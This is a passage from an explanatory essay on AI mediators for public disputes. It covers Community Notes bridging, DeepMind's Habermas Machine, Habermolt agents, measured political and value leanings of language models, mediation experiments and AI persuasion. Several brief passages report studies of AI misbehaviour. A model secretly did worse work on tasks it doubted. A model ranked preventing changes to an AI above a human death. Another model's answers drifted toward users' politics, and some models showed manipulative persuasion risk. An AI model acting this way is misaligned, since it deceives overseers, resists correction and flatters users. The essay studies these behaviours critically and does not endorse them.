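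Community Notes, on the social network X, avoids fixed groups. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes for helpfulness. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the programme, describes how the software chooses which notes to publish. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

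r̂<sub>un</sub> = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

The number μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity. f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers entirely from the ratings. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining number, i<sub>n</sub>, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain. X publishes a note if i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, labels it unhelpful if i<sub>n</sub> is −0.08 or less, and labels it "needs more ratings" if i<sub>n</sub> is in between.

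The software chooses the numbers that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i<sub>u</sub> and i<sub>n</sub> is five times the penalty on the viewpoint numbers, so the software attributes approval to viewpoint where possible.

This example ignores the penalties and assumes that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and 900 raters have viewpoint +1 while 100 have −1. If all of the 900 and none of the 100 find a note helpful, the values that fit are i<sub>n</sub> = 0.3 and f<sub>n</sub> = 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X keeps this note hidden, although 90 per cent of raters find it helpful. If 80 per cent of each side find another note helpful, i<sub>n</sub> is 0.6 and X publishes it. X labels the hidden note "needs more ratings", though more ratings of the same kind wouldn't get it published.

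*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outsiders can reproduce these decisions from public code and data, which most recommendation systems don't allow. However, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that the official software places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints to avoid reading patterns into too little data. If a mediator did the same and its scale ran from farms to households, it might miss a division between landlords and tenants.

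### Whom bridging leaves out

Bridging helps people near the middle of the main divide. It also helps a small camp on one side of that divide, because its approval becomes necessary. It works against anyone whose complaint has little support in the main camps. Suppose 3,000 residents near an old factory say their wells are contaminated and want the pact to pay for tests. Most farmers and most other households vote against this because it would raise their bills. The complaint may be just, but it scores badly with every large group.

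It would also lose an ordinary majority vote. Bridging does worse than majority rule when the people responsible for an injustice form a camp of their own. If the factory owners and their allies made up a tenth of the city and everyone else supported the tests, a majority would approve the tests, but a bridging score could rank them low. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) observes that these scores determine which information reaches the public and which contributors shape debate.

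Defenders of bridging answer that it isn't meant to decide who is right. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who set out the general idea in 2023, say it aims to build enough trust across divides for people to disagree productively. They contrast it with ranking by engagement, which often rewards content that angers the other side. Bridging also gives people a reason to phrase complaints in ways their opponents can accept, and it makes it harder for one organised camp to take over a forum by numbers alone. A small camp that would lose every majority vote can at least block statements that treat it with contempt.

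This is a good defence of Community Notes, where people can still argue under the post when a note is hidden. It is weaker for a mediator that drafts a binding pact, because a clause that lacks support across groups may disappear. Polis reduces this danger by reporting the statements typical of each group as well as those the groups share. But a complaint from 3,000 people with bad wells, scattered among groups of several hundred thousand, wouldn't appear in either set. Somebody would have to read it and take its content seriously, however few people had voted for it.

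## The Habermas Machine and the values in its design

A mediator that read every complaint and revised its draft in response might not leave out the contaminated wells. The best-known attempt to build one is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind designed to write statements that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

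The Habermas Machine's designers did not build it to favour either side of any political question, so it has a good claim to be neutral in aim. But they had to decide what to count as success, which questions people would discuss and how to combine the answers.

### From five opinions to one statement

The machine works with groups of about five people, and each question takes around 15 minutes. The question might be whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing a private paragraph of between 10 and 200 words, and then:

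1. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
2. A smaller reward model takes each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the 16.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method turns the predicted rankings into a winner.
4. The machine repeats these steps to get several winners. People rank them, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
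5. Each person writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce new statements, and people vote again.
6. People choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

Most of the voting is therefore simulated. If people see four statements in a round, the machine has already rejected 60 others that they never see.

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest link, the victory with the fewest votes. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. A's chain to C through B has a weakest link of six votes, while C's direct victory over A has only five, so A ranks above C. A also beats B directly with six votes, while B can reach A only through C's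 five-vote victory, so A ranks above B too and wins.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for choosing this method. It is fairly robust to strategic voting, and near-copies of a statement don't affect the contest between the others. The second reason matters a lot when a language model writes all the candidates, because many will be alike. Under the Borda count, two near-copies were enough to make draft C win.

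Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the reward model on those groups' rankings. This breaks LawZero's rule of consequence invariance, because people's reactions to the machine's own statements determined what it learned. The training objective also refers to something in the world, namely people's approval.

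People may approve of a statement because it describes what they already think or because it changes their minds as they read, and we can't tell which from their ratings alone. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They didn't train it to promote any view, but they warn that a system able to persuade people could learn to argue manipulatively.

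### How people responded

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statement was usually longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

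The machine modestly outperformed amateurs who had no chance to revise. Professional mediators can ask questions and return to the parties with a new draft. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, as it wrote a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's summary credits the machine with greater "perceived fairness", but of these ratings, only the one about the writer's own opinion supports that.

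In the main experiments, 349 groups preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. People may like a text more after working on it, so the researchers tested another 50 groups in which one version of the machine ignored the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't. The earlier system also responded to what individuals wrote. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others on a seven-point scale.

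The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions instead, and the score didn't change. This suggests that the group statement had an effect that reading other people's views did not. However, statements by human mediators had a similar effect in the rounds where they beat the machine's, so the effect may not depend on the AI. The experiment also didn't compare the machine with an ordinary conversation, in which people could have answered each other.

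### The weight of the minority

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program to turn each opinion and statement into a long list of numbers, then measured where each fell on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. The minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the critiques.

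If the majority's opinions are at +1 on this line and the minority's are at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. The revised statement still leans towards the majority, but less than the first one did, probably because people in the minority had more to object to in the first statement and the machine used their objections.

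If fairness means influence in proportion to headcount, this extra weight gives the minority slightly too much. A critic of majority rule could reply that the people who must give way have the strongest claim to shape the wording. The residents with contaminated wells would probably do better here than under a bridging score, if one of them was in the group and wrote a critique.

Although the minority gained influence over the text, the majority side gained supporters somewhat more often. It grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority side grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

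### Groups that moved together

The researchers next ran a small citizens' assembly online. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions without hearing from experts. Division fell again, by a similar amount. Because all the groups discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

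| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but that could have been chance.

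On asylum, a minority became a narrow majority. If one mediator served a whole country, a shift of this size could decide policy, so its cause matters. The groups may have moved together because the same arguments persuade most people who hear them, or because the same model wrote all their statements.

To test the second explanation, Tessler and colleagues counted how often a group's statements leaned further towards "agree" than its middle opinion did. They then checked whether groups with more of these statements moved further towards agreement. The estimated link was 0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so it wasn't statistically significant. They read this as evidence against bias in the model. The result counts against a strong effect, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

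The test also measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no. In a discussion of compulsory voting that the LessWrong explainer reproduces, the machine's winning statement proposed that the government raise turnout without coercion, an idea that no participant had suggested. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for not voting. The new idea may have helped them agree. But a mediator can influence a group through its choice of which ideas to introduce, even if its statements lean towards neither yes nor no.

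### Agreement as the aim

The DeepMind team made all the main design choices, the most basic of which was to aim for agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that this misreads Habermas. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it. A discussion can therefore succeed by showing that the parties' positions are irreconcilable, but that outcome is a failure for a machine built to produce agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

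Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a "settled disagreement" rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In their later paper on AI mediation and democracy, they suggest the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also say that the output should be a proposal for people to revise or reject, which answers Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine treats its result as final.

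This is a fair reply about what the machine can write, but the procedure still picks a winner even if everybody dislikes all the statements. The city could add "none of these" to each vote, or reward the mediator for describing the dispute accurately. Under the current design, the farmers and households might endorse a paragraph about the value of water to the whole community. With either change, the council might learn that the two sides agree about leaks and meters but neither will compromise on the old contracts.

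### What an endorsement means

The experiments measured success mainly by how strongly people endorsed the statements, but people may endorse a statement because it commits them to very little. *Habermolt*, which compared ten ways of producing a group statement, offers some evidence of this. Two AI judges scored each method's statements on how well they represented the participants and how close they came to a policy that somebody could carry out. Statements chosen by a Schulze vote did best on representation, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality.

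Statements produced by a single request to a language model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9 for practicality. The judges disagreed about how well these statements represented participants. One preferred them to a baseline statement on this measure in 26 per cent of clear cases, and the other in 87 per cent. *Habermolt* treats the trade-off between practicality and representation as real, but its size depends heavily on the judge. The comparison covered only ten discussions, and no participants judged the results.

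A council that cares about the pact could use a measure closer to its needs, such as whether people would sign the text and still follow it a year later. "Everyone should use water responsibly" would be widely endorsed but score badly on that measure. "Farms will cut their use by 20 per cent by June" might score better on it despite winning less endorsement, with households and farms divided, but the council would at least know whether it had a workable pact.

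People might also endorse a statement partly because a machine wrote it. The participants knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about the machine's perceived objectivity. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. People who think the machine simply found what they had in common may not realise that somebody chose the rule for finding it.

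The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who expect a machine to be neutral may examine its statements less critically. Sætra wants researchers to test whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a human wrote them. This inexpensive experiment would show how much of the 56 per cent came from the words themselves.

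People can also trust AI mediators too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this kind of reluctance an "AI penalty" and link it to a new "deliberative divide". Both problems could occur together. If residents who distrust AI stay away and those who take part trust it too much, the council would see high approval from an unrepresentative group.

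In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues discuss distrust more than excessive trust. They suggest explaining how the system works, showing people what the reward model predicts about them, and letting them correct those predictions. These measures would also help with excessive trust, since people who saw the machine predict their rankings wrongly would have less reason to think it objective.

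### Questions that people didn't choose

The researchers wrote 175 seed questions and used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 more. They vetted the questions, partly to remove those likely to provoke offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that the designers and their model set the political agenda, and that the published papers don't define terms such as "extremist" or "offensive". The wording of questions can matter too. In one seed question, the researchers asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" corporation taxes, which could suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot.

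Protecting paid volunteers from abuse is reasonable, and Palomo Hernández accepts that other people could supply the questions when the machine is in use. But the filter may also have made the results look better. The machine had no measurable effect on views about Brexit, and the discarded questions may have included others on which people's views are just as entrenched. If participants had nominated the questions themselves, division might have fallen less on average.

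For the water pact, a filter could decide the outcome. The question "Should the city cancel the farms' contracts?" is likely to provoke angry comments. If the company filtered it out, the households could deliberate for weeks without discussing their main complaint.

The machine also doesn't give people any information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it only looks for common ground among participants who are already informed. It doesn't check facts either, so if all five members of a group believe the reservoir holds twice as much water as it does, their statement may well repeat the error. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first. Adding this stage could improve the statements, but somebody would have to choose the experts.

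### Participants who never meet

Participants write twice and judge the machine's statements three times, but they never talk to each other. Palomo Hernández and Sætra both argue that this isn't deliberation, because nobody has to give reasons to anyone else or respond to an objection. Sætra adds that the researchers measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand one another.

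Tessler and colleagues kept participants apart so that nobody could dominate the discussion and people could say what they thought without worrying about how others would react. A human mediator may meet each party in a separate room for the same reasons. In follow-up surveys, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their own. *The Peacemaking Machine* (The GovLab, 2025) describes a 2025 talk in which Tessler accepted that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses emotional cues and personal bonds, and suggested combining it with elements of ordinary discussion.

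In one such combination, people would write privately, read the machine's first statement and discuss it together before writing critiques. The discussion could give loud people back the influence that the private stage was meant to limit. But a farmer who has listened to a family with bad wells may be more willing to keep a promise to pay for tests. Conversation probably matters more for a pact that a million people have to keep than for a statement that only advises the council.

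### Writing, predicting and counting

In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues divide fairness into three parts: how the system writes candidates, how it predicts people's rankings and how it combines them. The original machine had no mechanism to make the candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all 16 candidates for a water statement proposed keeping the old contracts, even a perfect vote would select a statement that kept them. Tessler and colleagues now think the candidates should reflect the range of opinions in the group. A designer could go further and reserve some places for statements written from the minority's point of view.

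Errors in predicting rankings can give some people less influence than others, even when every predicted vote has the same weight. Suppose 550 of 1,000 residents prefer statement B and 450 prefer A. The reward model correctly predicts the preferences of 90 per cent of A's supporters but only 70 per cent of B's, because B's supporters write in a style that was less common in its training data. A therefore gets 405 + 165 = 570 predicted votes to B's 430, and wins the simulated election even though most residents prefer B.

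This makes the training sample important. The machine was trained on data from 2,473 people in the UK, most of them willing users of an online research platform, and people over 65 were underrepresented. It worked about as well in the representative assembly, which is reassuring, though an average over 200 people could hide poor results for a small group. A city could train its reward model on local residents, and the mediator could ask people follow-up questions when its predictions of their preferences were uncertain. Using a bigger model may not replace special training, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model without that training, was worse at predicting people's rankings than the small reward model.

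To combine the predictions, the 2022 system used scores instead of votes. Let *u*<sub>i</sub> be person *i*'s predicted agreement with a statement and *n* the number of people. The group's score is

W<sub>α</sub> = [(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

The designer chooses α. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average of everyone's agreement. When α is 1, the formula needs a separate definition, and the score is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's agreement. As α rises, the least satisfied people count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied person counts.

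Suppose four people would score one statement 7 and a fifth would score it 2, while all five would score another statement 5. The first statement has the higher average, 6 against 5, and also wins at α = 1, by 5.4 to 5. The second wins if only the lowest score counts, by 5 to 2. The Schulze method picks the first because four of the five people prefer it.

Yet when Bakker and colleagues tried different settings on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. The candidates may have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter. If so, critics who focus on the rule should pay more attention to the model that writes the candidates. The rules could still give different results in a dispute like the water pact, where some people stand to lose far more than others.

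Palomo Hernández's criticism that the system maximises a utilitarian total applies to the 2022 version. The later machine uses votes, which avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences and give people less to gain by exaggerating. But votes don't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, which Spang and Coeckelbergh object to in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*.

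Tessler and colleagues answer that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. Having an explicit rule is an advantage over telling a chatbot to be fair, because outsiders can inspect the rule and argue about it. But the farmers and households would still disagree about how much the loss of an orchard should count, and the machine can't settle that disagreement.

### Building up from small tables

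The layered scheme for 1,000 residents, with its tables of ten and clusters of ten tables, goes well beyond the small groups that DeepMind tested. Tessler and colleagues expected newer language models to be able to read 1,000 opinions at once, so the main reason for the layers is to let people check the result. Nobody can easily tell whether a statement based on 1,000 paragraphs reflects them all or includes opinions that the model made up.

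The layers create a problem familiar from electoral districts. If the statement at each stage simply followed the majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, even if the other 784 all disagreed. Random seating would make this extremely unlikely, but seating people by neighbourhood could make it much more likely, since farmers tend to live near other farmers. The machine's tendency to include minority views would reduce the effect but not remove it. A view spread thinly across the tables could instead vanish in the first round, so the seating plan can help one minority and harm another of the same size.

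The later rounds would also use the machine in a way its training didn't cover. The reward model learned to predict what a person thinks from a paragraph that person wrote. In the second round, it would read statements the machine had written for whole tables, which may not show how divided the tables were. The council could guard against this by passing each table's vote counts and main objections to the next round, and by asking all 1,000 residents to vote on the last few statements themselves. Tessler and colleagues say the approach still needs testing in real settings.

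### A successor in public use

Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that DeepMind hadn't released the machine for public use and that only its own team had tested it, although the team did publish its questions and training data. The closest successor is Habermolt, a public website that Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's designers, helped develop. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions among 159 AI agents, each representing a user.

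An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins discussions on its own. It can write candidate statements and rank those written by others. The discussions have no fixed rounds. When somebody adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, and the Schulze method picks a new winner. Each agent can move the statement when it returns.

This saves people time, but it makes the accuracy of each agent much more important. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. The average similarity scores were 0.75 and 0.65, where identical texts would score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. *Habermolt* suggests that the model's own assumptions about a topic may be replacing what it knows about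 the user, though the comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and the website emails them each week about the agent action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. If the city used agents like these, the council might receive a million opinions that agree mainly because the same few models wrote them.

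## Measured leanings of language models and their influence at scale

Opinions that come from the same few models may also share those models' leans, or tendencies to favour one party, view or outcome. A lean may come from a preference the model learned or only from a skewed mix of training text, and most tests can't distinguish these causes. The households would lose the same water either way, so a measured lean is more direct evidence against neutrality than against goal-freedom.

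### Forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for stable preferences in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A model saw two at a time and had to answer with only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever option came first, and counted how often it picked each one.

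They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x), with a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If two averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

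Utilities can predict a model's choices only if those choices are consistent, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent. The largest ones made circular choices, picking *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

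Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives in each country, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny this preference if asked directly.

A ratio like this can come from a fairly weak tendency. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises an outcome's utility by 0.23. A utility gap of 0.23 between two countries then gives an exchange rate of ten to one. But with the same variances as before, a model choosing between equal numbers of lives would pick the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time.

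The political results matter more for a mediator. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 American policy proposals and compared the models with simulated politicians. The models clustered on the left. Larger models also had more similar utilities in general, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. A council that bought mediators from five companies might therefore get five with the same political lean.

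### The same choice in another task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that a model's answers depend much less on how a question is phrased than on the task the model is given. They asked models to make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the models' answers to the bare question. In a test that ranked countries, rewording the question significantly changed one model's choices in 10 per cent of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37 per cent.

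They then retested 50 outcomes on five models. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was about two and a half times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

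These shifts were consistent, with all five models moving towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when answering the question alone. So Trhlik and colleagues have shown that a lean measured in one setting may not carry over to another, not that models have no lean. They also leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the reader wants. The council would learn more by testing a mediator on draft clauses about water than by asking it to compare parrots with property rights.

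Consistent choices in a quiz may also have little effect on a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of seven newer models, again found very consistent choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. But the study also found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. In November 2026, however, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work, without saying so, on some tasks it had ethical doubts about.

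### Political slant

AI companies run their own tests for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as essays for and against a policy, and checks whether the model helps equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 passed in 95 per cent of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of bias in the political ones. Both companies used their own models as graders.

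Princeton researchers took a more realistic approach, described in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). About a week after the American midterm elections, 167 people in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask ChatGPT questions through their own accounts. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

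The average answer was 0.66 points from neutral, and the judges rated 36 per cent of answers as roughly neutral. On a repeated set of news questions, the answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democrats both before and after the election. These figures are preliminary and depend on where the judges put the neutral point. An accurate account of the news might also count as slanted if the month's events reflected badly on one party.

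The audit also found that when ChatGPT could remember earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, although this could have been chance. If a water mediator did the same, farmers and households who asked about the same draft would each get an account that suited them. They might sign believing that the draft gave them what they wanted, and find out later that it did not.

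ChatGPT recommended candidates more often after the election than before it. Before, the researchers asked whom to vote for given some priority, such as the cost of living, and it recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, they asked whom the user *should have* voted for, and it recommended one in 34 of 616. Most of these recommendations favoured Democrats. The researchers can't tell whether the date or the past tense caused the change. Either way, a mediator that passed a neutrality test before the water talks could behave differently once the council had signed the pact.

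### Whose words count

A mediator also has to report what people say, and it can do this unfairly even if it has no view on water policy. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), Yusen Zhang and colleagues compared each group's share of the views in reviews, social media posts and transcripts with its share of the summary. Summaries by nine language models often underrepresented some groups, as did summaries written by people.

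If 30 of 100 residents object to a clause and only one of the ten sentences in a summary covers their objections, they get a third of their proportional space, even if every sentence is true. The models in that study are now old, and the best current ones may do better. But human summaries had the same fault, so a mediator that only matched a competent human summarizer could still underrepresent the minority.

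A model may also give the same argument more weight from one person than from another. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports tests in which two simulated users argued opposite sides of a political question to a model. The researchers gave the same positions to users with different politics to separate the speaker's effect from the argument's. As the title indicates, the speaker affected how receptive the model was. In the water talks, an objection to the farms' contracts might count for more from a resident who sounds like an engineer than from one who sounds like an activist.

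A model's predictions of what people want can also contradict one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded that no single stable scale in dollars could account for a model's estimates of how much each option is worth to a person. A mediator that used such estimates to calculate a fair bargain might give the households more or less water depending on how the software asked its questions.

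### AI mediators in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators directly in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their imaginary dispute, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, and either can walk away.

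The researchers recruited 164 people to play the seller in disputes with GPT-4o, which played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a person mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, not professional mediators. In the AI condition, a small model read each message and rated the need for help from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote to both sides.

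Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. Both kinds of mediator could see these points and the buyer's.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended in a walkout | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Chances to step in that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The differences in walkouts could easily be due to chance. The AI did better than human mediators at calming people. After it wrote, the average score for anger, fear and sadness in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, while the score did not fall significantly after human mediators wrote. However, a language model assigned these scores, and its anger ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings.

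The AI's suggestions may also have helped the parties find better deals. When the buyer and seller cared about different things, which left more room for a trade, sellers scored more points with an AI mediator than with a human one. Buyers also scored more, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the difference in combined scores narrowly missed significance.

Hale and Gratch didn't test whether the gains were even. The significant result for sellers doesn't show that they gained more than buyers, because the two estimates were similar and both were imprecise. The combined score can't settle the matter either. The buyer assigned 57 points to a refund and 16 to the removal of the seller's review. The average seller assigned 38.9 points to avoiding a refund and 30.3 to the removal of the buyer's review. Suppose both reviews come down and nobody apologises:

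| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| Partial refund | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |

A mediator aiming for the largest total would push for the full refund, which gives the buyer more than twice as many points as the seller. The human mediators had a reason to do this because their bonus depended on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. Professional standards discourage fees that depend on results.

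The scores also leave out anything not on the list of issues. In both of the AI proposals that Hale and Gratch reproduce, a buyer who returns the jersey for a full refund pays the return postage. Postage wasn't a listed issue, so this cost wouldn't appear in the buyer's score. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but a mediator that kept adding small terms like this could favour sellers without affecting the measured results.

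The experiment's main weakness is that an AI played every buyer. Two angry people might respond to an AI mediator differently from one person arguing with a machine.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate all the parties in six negotiations from Harvard teaching materials, on subjects such as healthcare and environmental policy. In the hardest setting, where everyone held firm, agreement rose by 10.65 percentage points with a mediator designed to recognise social problems and by 7.01 with a generic one. An AI judge scored agreement by comparing the parties' positions in pairs, so the score would rise whether everyone compromised or the weakest party gave up everything it had asked for.

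An AI that assists a human mediator raises similar problems. For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals, and 16 were interested in an AI that could help during sessions without taking over. But the AI would have to put somebody's values first: those of the mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the talks or the client paying for them. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that any choice will conflict with what at least one of them wants. In the city, the council pays for the mediator and also wants a signed pact.

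### How far a lean moves people

A lean in a mediator's messages does little harm unless people respond to it, and they respond a lot when AI openly tries to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 after weeks of notice and paid research. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

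The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made only 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

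A model can also change people's minds without being instructed to. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When researchers told the model to supply relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points on average, which was not detectably less than with the standard instructions. The effect weakened sharply only when they told the model to persuade without using evidence. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model shifted opinions even when researchers hadn't instructed it to persuade.

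These results matter for a mediator that explains a draft pact to residents, because its choice of facts could sway them even if its only aim were to answer their questions. Its influence might also depend on which company supplies the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

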